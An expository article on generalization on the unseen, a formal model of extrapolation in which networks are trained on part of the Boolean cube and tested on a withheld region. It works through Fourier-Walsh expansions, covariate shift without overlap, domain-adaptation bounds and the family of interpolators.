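# Generalization on the unseen: training on part of the Boolean cube and testing on the withheld part

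## Training on part of the Boolean cube and testing on the rest

Generalization on the unseen (GOTU) is a formal model of extrapolation in machine learning. A researcher picks a function whose inputs are strings of bits, sets aside a structured region of the possible inputs, trains a neural network on all the other inputs with correct labels, and then measures the network's error on the withheld region. For example, the region might consist of all strings whose second bit is −1, so that this bit is always +1 in the training data.

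The model grew out of a practical difficulty in arithmetic and logic, where almost any combination of symbols is a valid input. The number of combinations grows exponentially with length, so even a very large training set tends to have gaps. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, call these gaps "holes" in the sampled domain. They give length as the typical case, since every training set has a longest input and a longer one is always possible. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of the setting, adds the case of a network that learns a voting rule from a polarized electorate and then has to apply it to an unpolarized one. GOTU assumes a single hole with an exact boundary and training data that cover every input outside it.

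### Functions on the Boolean cube

Each input is a string of d bits x₁, x₂, and so on, with each bit written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. The set of all 2ᵈ such strings is the Boolean cube; for d = 3, the eight strings are the corners of an ordinary cube. The target function f assigns a real number, often +1 or −1, to every string.

The ±1 notation pays off when bits multiply. A product of distinct bits, such as x₁x₃, is a monomial. It equals +1 when an even number of its bits are −1 and equals −1 otherwise, so a monomial computes the parity of its bits. No bit ever needs to appear squared, because xᵢ² = 1. Monomials are enough to build every function on the cube. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that each f has exactly one expression of the form

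f(x) = Σ f̂(T) · χ(T).

Here T runs over the subsets of {1, …, d}, χ(T) is the product of the bits xᵢ with i in T (the constant 1 when T is empty), and f̂(T) is a real coefficient. This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion of f. It is unique because the 2ᵈ monomials span the space of functions on the cube, which has dimension 2ᵈ, and so form a basis.

A short formula gives each coefficient:

f̂(T) = E[f(x) · χ(T)],

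where E is the average over all 2ᵈ strings with equal weight. The formula works because two different monomials multiply to something that averages to zero, while a monomial times itself is always 1. Averaging f against χ(T) therefore wipes out every term of the expansion except the one for T.

The majority vote of three bits shows the formula at work. The function Maj returns whichever of +1 and −1 occurs at least twice. The bit x₁ agrees with the majority on six of the eight strings and disagrees on two, so its coefficient is (6 − 2)/8 = ½, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same coefficient. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only when all three bits are equal, which happens on two strings, so its coefficient is (2 − 6)/8 = −½. The constant and the three products of two bits all average to zero. The expansion is

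Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The degree of a monomial is the number of bits in it, and the degree of a function is the largest degree among the monomials in its expansion. Three-bit majority therefore has degree 3. By Parseval's identity, a function's squared coefficients add up to the average of f², which is 1 for a function with values ±1. Majority has four squared coefficients of ¼ each, so three quarters of the total comes from monomials of degree 1 and one quarter from the monomial of degree 3.

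### The definition

Call the withheld set of inputs U, the unseen region, and the rest of the cube the seen region. Abbe and colleagues (2024) begin with a broad definition in which training inputs come only from the seen region and test inputs come from the whole cube. They then assume that the training set is the entire seen region and that the learned function f̃ matches f on all of it. Test inputs from the seen region would now contribute an error of zero, so the authors test on U alone:

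GOTU(f, f̃, U) = E[ℓ(f̃(X), f(X))], with X uniform on U.

Here ℓ is a loss function, and the paper's experiments use the squared difference between the two values. The average loss is the GOTU error.

Suppose the target is the majority of three voters, and that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in the training data. Six of the eight strings are available, and U consists of (−1, −1, +1) and (−1, −1, −1). The right answer on both is −1. A lookup table of training examples has no entry for either. A learner with a built-in assumption that reversing every vote reverses the outcome would get both right, because the reversed strings (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, +1, +1) are in the seen region. Abbe and colleagues mention that a suitable model could exploit this symmetry of majority. A learner without the assumption still produces a value on each missing string, but the training labels do not constrain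 that value.

Statistical learning theory traditionally splits a learner's error into three parts. Approximation error arises when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the target. Estimation error comes from chance variation in a finite sample, and optimization error comes from how the training algorithm searches for parameters. GOTU has no estimation error, as Pushkin and colleagues stress, because the training set contains every seen input rather than a sample of them. It also has no approximation error if the model is large enough.

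That last condition is slightly stronger than a perfect training score. A linear model can fit the product x₁x₂ on three of the four patterns of two bits (x₁ + x₂ − 1 does it) but cannot represent it on all four. To rule out limited capacity as a cause of error on U, the model must be able to represent the target itself as well as the training labels. Large networks on small Boolean tasks usually can. Many functions agree with f on the seen region and differ from it on U, and the GOTU error then depends on which of them the training algorithm reaches. That algorithm is in most cases gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the training error.

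Accuracy on the withheld part can depend on the learner even when the training data stay the same. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, on the product of two bits with one of the four patterns withheld. The default network labelled 100% of the seen inputs and 0% of the unseen ones correctly in all five runs. The researchers then added a mask to the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that control which input positions interact, and set it at the start of training to favour interaction between the two relevant bits. With the mask, accuracy was 100% on both seen and unseen inputs. They designed the mask from knowledge of the task, so the result does not show that a network would find the rule unaided. But a shortage of samples or capacity cannot explain the gap, because both networks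 had the same training data and the same training accuracy.

Experiments do not always meet the definition's assumptions. On another task of Ma and colleagues, a sum of products over cyclic triples of bits, the default transformer averaged only 93.59% on the seen inputs, so its 4.14% on the unseen inputs reflects both poor extrapolation and incomplete learning. Complete training data are also hard to generate, because each extra bit doubles the size of the cube. Abbe and colleagues used d = 15 for their main experiments, where the cube has 32,768 strings and the whole seen region can still be generated, but they also accept a large sample in its place.

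The uniform test distribution is also a choice. The same authors regard it as the natural first case for arithmetic and logic and say that one could relax it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) relaxed it for the target "all bits are 1" on strings of 20 bits (written as 0 and 1), the last five of which were always 1 in training. The test drew on only six strings, the all-ones string and the five strings whose only 0 is among the last five bits, and a transformer scored 100%. This score is not strictly a GOTU error, because U contains more than a million strings here and the all-ones string is not one of them.

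### From Pointer Value Retrieval to a frozen bit

This line of work took the practice of testing on deliberately withheld combinations from a benchmark, *Pointer Value Retrieval*. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) wanted tasks that a network could not solve by recalling similar examples. In each task, part of the input is a pointer, whose value determines where in the input the answer lies. The simplest version uses a row of eleven digits. If the leftmost digit is m, the label is the digit in position m + 2, so a pointer of 3 selects the fifth position. In harder versions, the pointer selects several neighbouring digits, and the label is an aggregate of them, such as their sum modulo 10 or their median.

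Zhang and colleagues then kept certain values out of certain positions during training and tested only on inputs with those values in those positions. In one experiment they arranged four handwritten digits in a two-by-two block with the pointer at the top left. A pointer of 0 to 3 selected the top right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The training blocks never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 at the bottom left, or a 7, 8, 9 or 0 at the bottom right, though all these digits occurred elsewhere in the block. Two standard image-recognition networks reached 100% accuracy in training but ended up below chance on the withheld blocks. Their output scores showed that this happened because they had learned to rule out the correct labels. When the pointer was 0, the label was never 1, 2 or 3 in training and always one of those three in testing.

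A further experiment, on rows of digits, had the opposite result. Training excluded the string 0, 1, …, m from the window, along with up to all of its rearrangements, for windows of two and three digits. Testing used only rows whose window held an excluded string. The networks scored 100%, leaving aside runs in which training itself failed. The labels may explain part of the difference. Under the sum modulo 10, the label of the excluded window (0, 1) still appears in training with other windows, such as (2, 9), so nothing in the data counts against that label.

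Because the task involved images, ten digit values and limited samples, it was hard to tell what determined success or failure. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) reduced the problem to bits. The group included all four of the benchmark's authors. In their Boolean version, the first p bits form the pointer, the pointer selects a window of w consecutive bits, and a fixed Boolean function of the window gives the label. With three pointer bits, for example, 101 is binary for 5 and selects the sixth window, because 000 selects the first.

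They also simplified the withholding. In their "canonical holdout", one bit k is always +1 during training while the others are independent fair coin tosses, and during testing bit k takes both values with equal probability. The unseen region is the half of the cube where xₖ = −1. Freezing a bit is cruder than barring a string from every window, but they argued that it preserves the essential feature of the benchmark. Freezing bit k at +1 removes some strings from the windows that cover it, but those strings still appear in other windows, and a network could in principle combine what it learns from the different windows.

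The 2022 paper measures error as half the mean squared error over the whole cube. If the network fits the seen half exactly, all of that error comes from the unseen half, U. Averaging over the whole cube rather than over U alone halves the error, and the factor of one half in the loss halves it again, so the GOTU error under plain squared loss is four times the 2022 figure for the same network.

Abbe and colleagues (2022) left other withheld regions to future work. A year later, the conference version of *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio, Lotfi and Rizk, 2023) gave the general definition, with an arbitrary withheld region U. It won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The 2024 text is the extended version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

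### Unseen regions and unsampled inputs

If U can be any set, the definition may be too broad. A cube with d = 40 has about a trillion strings, so a training set of a million random strings leaves out almost all of them. If U were defined as all the strings left out, ordinary learning from random examples would count as generalization on the unseen.

Abbe and colleagues (2024) separate the two situations by restricting the target. They assume f is sparse, meaning it depends on only P of the d coordinates, where P is small and fixed while d may grow. They withhold some patterns of those P bits, and U is the set of all strings with a withheld pattern in those positions. The other d − P bits vary freely both inside and outside U.

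Suppose the label depends on P = 3 of the d = 40 bits. The three relevant bits have eight possible patterns, and each appears about 125,000 times among a million random strings. A new random string is almost certainly unsampled, meaning absent from the training set, but its relevant bits repeat a pattern whose label is already known. A network that has found the three relevant bits and learned the eight labels will classify it correctly. Now suppose the researcher withholds every string with the pattern (−1, −1, −1). These strings form the unseen region. More training data reduces the number of unsampled strings outside this region, but the withheld pattern stays absent even if the training set includes the entire remaining seven eighths of the cube.

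U's share of the cube depends only on which patterns are withheld. Withholding one of eight patterns removes an eighth of the cube for every d, and freezing one relevant bit always removes half. But the number of irrelevant coordinates can affect what a network learns. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on the product of four bits with one of them frozen. It came close to the true function when those four were the only coordinates, but this success faded quickly once they added a few irrelevant ones. Not all of their experiments use sparse functions. One of their main test functions depends on all fifteen bits, although the withheld pattern involves only three.

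### The running example

A small case from Abbe and colleagues (2022) shows the whole setup on four bits:

f(x) = (1 + x₁)/2 · x₂x₃ + (1 − x₁)/2 · x₃x₄.

This is Pointer Value Retrieval in miniature, with x₁ as the pointer. When x₁ = +1, the factor (1 + x₁)/2 equals 1 and the factor (1 − x₁)/2 equals 0, so the label is x₂x₃, the parity of the window made up of bits 2 and 3. When x₁ = −1, the factors swap values and the label is x₃x₄. The two windows overlap in x₃. Multiplying out the brackets gives the Fourier-Walsh expansion:

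f(x) = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄.

Two of the monomials have degree 2 and two have degree 3, so f has degree 3. The four squared coefficients are ¼ each and add up to 1, as they should for a function with values ±1.

Freezing x₂ at +1 leaves eight of the sixteen strings for training, and the other eight form U. Each row below covers the four strings that share the given values of x₁ and x₂.

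| x₁ | x₂ | Label | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | x₃ | seen |
| −1 | +1 | x₃x₄ | seen |
| +1 | −1 | −x₃ | unseen |
| −1 | −1 | x₃x₄ | unseen |

When the pointer is −1, the frozen bit x₂ lies outside the window, so the label is the same in both regions. When the pointer is +1, changing x₂ from +1 to −1 reverses the label. Flipping x₂ therefore changes the label on half of all strings, and this fraction is called the Boolean influence of x₂.

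The training data contain indirect evidence about the missing cases. When x₁ = −1, the label is the parity of the window (x₃, x₄), and all four combinations of values appear in the data, including those with −1 in first place. Someone who recognized the pointer and the common rule would apply that rule to the window (x₂, x₃) too. But a function that ignores x₂ fits the seen labels equally well, because the frozen bit x₂ enters the expansion only through ½x₂x₃ and ½x₁x₂x₃, which equal ½x₃ and ½x₁x₃ when x₂ = +1.

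## How withholding a region differs from covariate shift

In the four-bit example, the same function f labels the strings in both regions. Only the inputs change, since x₂ is always +1 in training and takes both values at test. Statisticians call a change of this sort covariate shift, a covariate being an input variable of a regression. Write q for probabilities in training and p for probabilities at test. Under covariate shift,

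q(x) ≠ p(x), but q(y | x) = p(y | x).

The inputs x follow a new distribution, and the rule that links an input to its label y stays the same.

The standard reference on covariate shift is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which deals with sample surveys and designed experiments. For example, a telephone survey might reach few young people, while the relation between age and opinion is the same for those it reaches as for everyone else. Shimodaira gives under-represented observations more weight when fitting the model.

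GOTU fits the definition of covariate shift, and Abbe and colleagues (2024) introduce it as an extreme case of distribution shift. But Shimodaira's remedy also requires a condition usually called overlap, which means that every input that can occur at test must have a positive probability in training. GOTU breaks this condition because it tests on inputs that are deliberately withheld from training.

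One could therefore call GOTU covariate shift without overlap, and there are good grounds for this reading. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) call overlap a "common strengthening" of covariate shift, so it is an addition to the definition rather than part of it. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lecture slides set two conditions for the related problem of correcting a biased sample: the labelling functions must be equal, and the support of the training distribution (the inputs with positive probability) must lie inside the support of the test distribution. A frozen bit satisfies both, because the seen half lies inside the cube.

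GOTU can correctly be called covariate shift because the labelling rule stays the same, but it lacks the overlap between training and test inputs found in the textbook case. Since q(y | x) is undefined for inputs that never occur in training, the definition places no constraint on the labels in U. A target that agreed with f on the seen region and reversed every label in U would satisfy it equally well.

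### Importance weighting and a nearly frozen bit

Let L(x) be the loss of a trained network on input x. A researcher wants the average loss at test but has labels only for training inputs. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) turns one average into the other:

Σ p(x) · L(x) = Σ q(x) · w(x) · L(x), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, so the researcher can estimate it from training examples or minimize it to fit a model suited to the test distribution. The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. This reweighting is valid only if q(x) is positive wherever p(x) is.

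A bit that is almost frozen shows what happens as overlap disappears. Suppose xₖ is −1 with probability ε in training and with probability ½ at test, while the other bits are fair coin tosses in both. The probabilities of the other bits cancel in the ratio, which leaves two weights:

- 1/(2ε) for strings with xₖ = −1
- 1/(2(1 − ε)) for strings with xₖ = +1

With ε = 0.01, the weights are 50 and about 0.505. Among 10,000 training strings, about 100 have xₖ = −1, and their weights add up to about 5,000, as do those of the other 9,900. The weighted sample has the right balance, but half of its weight is on about 100 strings, so the estimate is much noisier than one from 10,000 strings drawn from the test distribution.

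The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². The average weight under the training distribution is 1, and the average squared weight is 1/(4ε) + 1/(4(1 − ε)) = 1/(4ε(1 − ε)). In a large sample, the effective share is therefore

4ε(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.01 the share is 0.0396, so 10,000 strings are worth 396. This rule of thumb is exact only when the loss is unrelated to the weights, but it gives the right order of magnitude.

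| ε | Expected strings with xₖ = −1, out of 10,000 | Weight of each | Effective sample size from 4ε(1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 396 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 500 | 40 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

As long as ε is positive, more data can make up for the loss. For ε = 0.01, about 25 times as many strings would be enough. In the four-bit example, even 10,000 strings are enough. Each of the eight strings with x₂ = −1 appears 12 or 13 times on average, and the chance that any of them is missing is about 3 in 100,000. A lookup table of the training examples would then be correct on the whole cube.

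At ε = 0, computing the weight for U means dividing by zero, and the training set contains no strings from U to weight. Every seen string gets weight ½, so the weighted average equals the seen half's contribution to the full-cube loss and omits the contribution of U. A network that fits the seen region perfectly therefore has an estimated test loss of zero, whatever it outputs on U. The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², doesn't reveal the problem, because all the weights in the sample are equal and it comes out at the full 10,000.

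### Why a large model does not remove the problem

Weighting is not always necessary under covariate shift. Shimodaira showed that p(x)/q(x) is the best weight in large samples when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation. A straight line, for example, can fit one part of a curve well only by fitting another part poorly, and the weights determine which part it fits well. If the model is correct, there is no such trade-off, and unweighted fitting is best in large samples.

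In GOTU the network can represent the target, so Shimodaira's second case might seem to apply. In that case, as Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the true parameters minimize the expected loss under every input distribution, including the test distribution, so an estimate that comes close to them in training also does well at test. In linear regression, the extra test error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples.

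Training can recover the true parameters only if the training loss rises in every direction away from them. Suppose the target is x₂ and the model is a + b·x₂, so the true values are a = 0 and b = 1. Changing them to a = t and b = 1 − t leaves the prediction at x₂ = +1 unchanged and produces an error of 2t at x₂ = −1. If x₂ is −1 with probability ε, the expected squared error in training is 4εt², a parabola in t that gets flatter as ε shrinks. At ε = 0 every t fits the training data equally well, so the data no longer identify the parameters, even though the model is still correctly specified.

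### A bound on the test error

Domain adaptation is the study of learning from one distribution for use on another. Its theory offers a bound that needs neither overlap nor an identical labelling rule. In *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), a learner chooses a classifier h from a class H, using labelled examples from a source distribution S, and then applies it to a target distribution T. Let err_S(h) and err_T(h) be the probabilities that h gives a wrong label under each. With unlimited data, the bound is

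err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much S and T differ on the sets of inputs where two classifiers in H disagree. It is twice the largest difference between the probability of such a set under S and its probability under T. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier in H can achieve, and h* is the classifier that achieves it.

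The proof compares h with h*. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. By the definition of d, this rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on source inputs. That source rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

For a frozen coordinate, let H contain all functions from the cube to {+1, −1}, and let h fit the seen region perfectly. Then err_S(h) = 0, and λ = 0 because H contains f, which makes no errors. Every subset of the cube is a disagreement set, so the divergence d depends on the subset whose probability differs most between training and test, which is the seen region. The seen region has probability 1 in training. When the test covers the full cube, the seen region has probability ½ at test, so d = 1 and the bound is ½. When the test covers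 only U, the seen region has probability 0 at test, so d = 2 and the bound is 1.

These are the worst possible error rates. A classifier that is right on the entire seen half can be wrong on at most half of the cube, and an error rate on U cannot exceed 1. The function xₖ · f(x) reaches both limits, because it equals f when xₖ = +1 and −f when xₖ = −1. So the bound cannot be improved for this H, but it excludes no behaviour on U. The bound is also the same for every coordinate, even one that f does not depend on, although a classifier that is right on the seen half and ignores that coordinate makes no errors.

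The bound also barely changes when overlap disappears. With ε = 0.01, the strings with xₖ = +1 have probability 0.99 in training and 0.5 at test, so the bound is 0.49. With ε = 0, it is 0.50. Yet 10,000 samples almost certainly reveal the whole four-bit function when ε = 0.01, while no number of samples does when ε = 0. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that penalizing the distance between densities is often wasteful, and proposes a bound based on how much of the target support the source support covers. Coverage distinguishes the two cases because the training support is the whole cube when ε = 0.01 and half of it when ε = 0.

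A smaller class H can make the original bound informative. In the four-bit example, let H contain only the functions that ignore x₂. Their disagreement sets do not depend on x₂, and the other bits have the same distribution in training and at test, so d = 0. But f is no longer in H, so λ is positive. A classifier in H can still be right whenever x₁ = −1. When x₁ = +1, the best it can do is follow the seen label, which is wrong on half of these strings at test. Strings with x₁ = +1 make up half of the cube, so λ = ¼. The bound on the error falls from ½ to ¼ on the full cube and from 1 to ½ on U alone.

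These are the error rates of the function that fits the training data and ignores x₂. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the learner ignores x₂. The learner could not have computed λ, because λ depends on the labels in U.

### What no learner can guarantee

A bound for one classifier doesn't rule out a better algorithm, perhaps one that uses unlabelled test inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues considered every algorithm that receives a labelled source sample and an unlabelled target sample. They proved that covariate shift combined with only a small d or only a small λ does not guarantee success. In each case, they constructed distributions on which, for every learner, some labelling rule makes its error at least ½ with probability at least ½, however large the samples. Earlier work had shown that a small d and a small λ together are enough. Covariate shift therefore cannot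 replace either condition, and it is unnecessary when both hold.

One of their constructions uses evenly spaced points on a line. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the even-numbered ones. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign one label to the left of a cut-off and the other to the right. Since the two sets interleave, d is very small. But the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Both are consistent with the training data and with covariate shift, because the two sets have no point in common. A learner's error rates under the two possibilities add up to 1, so at least one is ½ or more.

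The argument also applies to a frozen bit. The functions f(x) and xₖ · f(x) have identical labels on the seen region and opposite labels on U. Each prediction of +1 or −1 on a string in U is right for one of them and wrong for the other, so the two error rates on U again add up to 1. Unlabelled strings from U would not help, since they are the same under both targets. The learner in Abbe and colleagues (2022) has even less information, as it receives no data from the test distribution.

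This is a worst-case result about guarantees that hold for every labelling rule, so it does not imply that a particular network fails on a particular target.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that weighting can do harm. Suppose the training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while the test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers assign 1 to the left of a cut-off and 0 to the right. The best unweighted cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies only the last tenth of the training inputs. Weighting towards the test inputs moves the cut-off to 1, which reduces the test error from 1 to 0 if the test labels are 1 but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are 0. If the training and test points in the last tenth are interleaved, both cases satisfy covariate shift, and the learner cannot tell them apart. On the cube with a frozen bit, weighting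 cannot make even this much difference to a network that fits every seen string, because it only changes the emphasis among strings the network already gets right.

It is also not enough for the training distribution to give every test point a positive probability. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that they could give every missing point in their examples a tiny probability without changing the outcome. The same is true of a nearly frozen bit. If xₖ = −1 with probability ε = 0.00001, a sample of 10,000 strings has about a 90% chance of containing no such string, which leaves the learner in the same position as at ε = 0. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the domain grows, even under strong assumptions about the two distributions and with a small class that contains a perfect classifier.

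### Assumptions that take the place of overlap

Some theories weaken the overlap assumption but still require it. *Engression* (2023), by Shen and Meinshausen, notes that earlier work assumed a bounded density ratio, which implies that the test support lies inside the training support. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) allows the ratio to be unbounded, provided that very large values are exponentially rare. But for a frozen bit the ratio does not exist on U, so this extension does not apply to GOTU.

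A theory of generalization beyond the training support has to restrict the target or how the inputs change. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, note that even two-layer networks have no guarantee outside the training support. They show that additive functions, f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature or group of features, do extrapolate under two conditions. Each feature must have roughly the same distribution in training and at test, and the covariance matrix of the features must be well-conditioned, so that no feature is nearly constant or nearly determined by the others. The joint distribution of the features may change much more.

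A frozen bit violates both conditions, because its own distribution changes from always +1 to an even split, and its variance in training is zero. The result is more useful when a combination is missing. Suppose the training data contain three of the four patterns of two bits, in equal proportions, and lack (−1, −1). Each bit is −1 in a third of the training data and in half of the full square, and the correlation between the bits is −½, so the conditions hold comfortably. If the target is additive, the missing value must be

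f(−1, −1) = f(+1, −1) + f(−1, +1) − f(+1, +1).

For f = x₁ + x₂ this gives 0 + 0 − 2 = −2, which is correct. For f = x₁x₂, which is not additive, it gives −3 instead of +1. Someone who assumed that the label is a product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ would get +1 from the same three labels, so the answer depends on the assumption about the target.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) also addresses missing combinations. Its theory treats an input as a pair of components and replaces the ordinary density ratio with a "combinatorial" one, built from separate distributions for each component. Test inputs can then be new pairings of familiar components. A frozen bit does not fit this pattern, because its value of −1 is new at test time, whichever component contains the bit.

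Shen and Meinshausen instead assume that noise enters the input before the function acts on it, so some training labels reflect the function's values at nearby, unrecorded inputs. They found that extrapolation then depends on fitting the whole distribution of labels, not just its average. A Boolean analogue shows why this can work. Suppose that every recorded xₖ is +1, but that in 10% of cases the bit flips to −1 before f computes the label, and the flip is not recorded. Strings with the same recorded bits would then have two different labels whenever xₖ matters, and the rarer one would be the label for xₖ = −1. GOTU has no such noise, so its labels on the seen region do not depend on f's values on U.

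Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, consider one or a few unlabelled test inputs outside the training support. They assume a model with hidden variables and a principle of minimal change between training and test. A typical case is a picture of a dog from an unfamiliar camera angle, where the change does not affect the label. Applied to a frozen bit, this principle would favour treating the bit as irrelevant. In the four-bit example, that is right when x₁ = −1 and wrong when x₁ = +1, and the training data do not distinguish the two cases.

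*Exactness at Inference* (2026) states the requirements more generally. A network can extrapolate if it can represent the mechanism that generates the labels and that mechanism is observable in the data. In one demonstration, three small networks with different activation functions fitted x² almost exactly between −3 and 3. All three departed from the curve immediately outside that interval, each in a direction set by its activation function, not by the shape of x². In GOTU, a large enough network can represent the target, but the effect of the frozen bit is not observable in the training data.

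The same paper describes an exception in which the true function levels off outside the training interval. A network whose output also levels off will then have a small error there without having learned anything about the region. Similarly, on the Boolean cube, a network that ignores a frozen bit scores perfectly on U whenever the target does not depend on that bit.

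## Why the training data do not determine the target

A network that ignores the frozen bit is one of many functions that fit the training data perfectly. With xₖ frozen at +1, a single formula covers all of them:

g(x) = f(x) + (1 − xₖ) · Δ(x).

Here Δ can be any real-valued function on the cube. On the seen region, 1 − xₖ is 0, so g agrees with f whatever Δ is. On U, 1 − xₖ is 2, so g differs from f by 2Δ. Every function g that agrees with f on the seen region has this form, with Δ = (g − f)/2. Functions in this family are usually called interpolators.

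In the running example the frozen bit is x₂, and different choices of Δ give very different results on U.

| Δ | Resulting function | Output on U | GOTU error (squared loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | f | the correct label | 0 |
| −½f | ½(1 + x₂)f | 0 | 1 |
| ½(1 + x₁)x₃ | ½(1 + x₁)x₃ + ½(1 − x₁)x₃x₄, which ignores x₂ | correct if x₁ = −1, wrong if x₁ = +1 | 2 |
| −f | x₂f | the wrong label | 4 |

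All four functions have zero training error, so the training data give no reason to prefer one to another.

Abbe and colleagues (2022) write the same family as ½(1 + x₂)h + ½(1 − x₂)r, where h is the function that ignores x₂ and r supplies the output on U. Setting r = 0 gives the second row of the table. (Their text pairs r = 0 with h, which looks like a slip, since h requires r = h.) The second-row function has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of any interpolator. By Parseval's identity, this sum equals the average of g² over the cube. The seen half contributes ½ to the average for every interpolator, so the sum is smallest when g is 0 on U. The second-row function gets no label on U right, but its squared error is half that of h, because 0 is 1 away from either label while a wrong label is 2 away.

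### How many functions fit

In the running example, U has eight strings, each of which could have the label +1 or −1, so 2⁸ = 256 functions with values ±1 fit the same training data. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions on the whole cube, and each of the eight seen labels halves the number of candidates. Further copies of the seen strings eliminate no more candidates. Each extra coordinate squares the number of functions that fit, giving 65,536 when d = 5 and about 4.3 billion when d = 6.

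A model that could represent only a few of these functions would leave less ambiguity, but large networks have no such limit. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers an architecture that can fit arbitrary labels on any m distinct inputs. If the training set has fewer than m inputs, the architecture can still fit it after a new input is added with any value. Some setting of the weights therefore has zero training loss and produces that value at the new input. The same reasoning applies to all of U at once, so a network that can fit arbitrary labels on all sixteen strings can represent each of the 256 functions with zero training loss.

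This argument shows that the settings exist, but not which one gradient descent reaches. Abbe and colleagues (2024) write that "all bets are off" on the unseen region, but they expect each training algorithm to have its own tendencies there. They find that several kinds of network tend towards the interpolator of lowest degree.

### Polynomials that vanish on the seen region

The factor 1 − xₖ works because it is zero on every seen string and nonzero on U. Other withheld regions need other factors, which Abbe and colleagues (2024) describe using algebraic geometry. Two functions have the same training labels if and only if their difference is zero on the seen region, so finding every interpolator amounts to finding every polynomial that vanishes there.

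These polynomials form the vanishing ideal of the seen region. The word "ideal" refers to two properties: the sum of two members is a member, and so is the product of a member with any polynomial. A finite list of generators v₁, …, vₙ is enough to describe the whole ideal, and every interpolator has the form

f + Δ₁v₁ + … + Δₙvₙ,

where the Δs are arbitrary functions. (Formally, the list of generators also includes xᵢ² − 1 for each bit, but these vanish on the entire cube and change nothing.) Three withheld regions need only one generator each.

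| Strings in U | Generator | Value on U | Identity in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₖ = −1 | 1 − xₖ | 2 | xₖ = 1 |
| x₁ = x₂ = −1 | (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) | 4 | x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| x₁x₂x₃ = −1 | 1 − x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | x₁x₂ = x₃ |

On the cube, a single generator is always enough. The function that equals 1 on U and 0 on the seen region works. If a function vanishes on the seen region, multiplying it by this generator leaves it unchanged, so it is a multiple of the generator. Each generator in the table is this one times 2 or 4. A longer list of generators can be more convenient if each one is simpler.

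The second row covers the majority vote when the training data include no case in which voters 1 and 2 both vote −1. With two labels missing, four functions with values ±1 fit the data. They correspond to Δ = 0, Δ = ½, Δ = ¼(1 + x₃) and Δ = ¼(1 − x₃). Only Δ = 0 gives the majority, and Abbe and colleagues see no reason to expect a trained network to learn it.

The fixed product in the third row, which appears in one of the main experiments, is harder to notice in a data set than a frozen bit. The seen patterns of (x₁, x₂, x₃) are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1) and (−1, −1, +1). Each bit takes both values equally often, and each pair takes all four patterns equally often, but the third bit always equals the product of the other two. The targets x₁x₂ and x₃ therefore have the same labels on the training data but opposite labels on U.

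When the right factor is not obvious, one can build the ideal string by string. The ideal of a single string (i₁, …, i_d) has the generators x₁ − i₁, …, x_d − i_d, and the ideal of several strings is the intersection of their separate ideals. Suppose there are two bits and the seen strings are (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A general function a + bx₁ + cx₂ + ex₁x₂ vanishes on both if

a + b + c + e = 0 and a − b − c + e = 0.

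Adding and subtracting these equations gives e = −a and c = −b, which leaves a(1 − x₁x₂) + b(x₁ − x₂). Since x₁(x₁ − x₂) = 1 − x₁x₂, the first term is also a multiple of x₁ − x₂, so x₁ − x₂ is the only generator needed. Abbe and colleagues also prove that if the withheld region depends on only k of the d bits, the generators for those k bits work for the whole cube. The other bits add no generators, but they enlarge the choice of Δ.

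### Averaging over the missing labels

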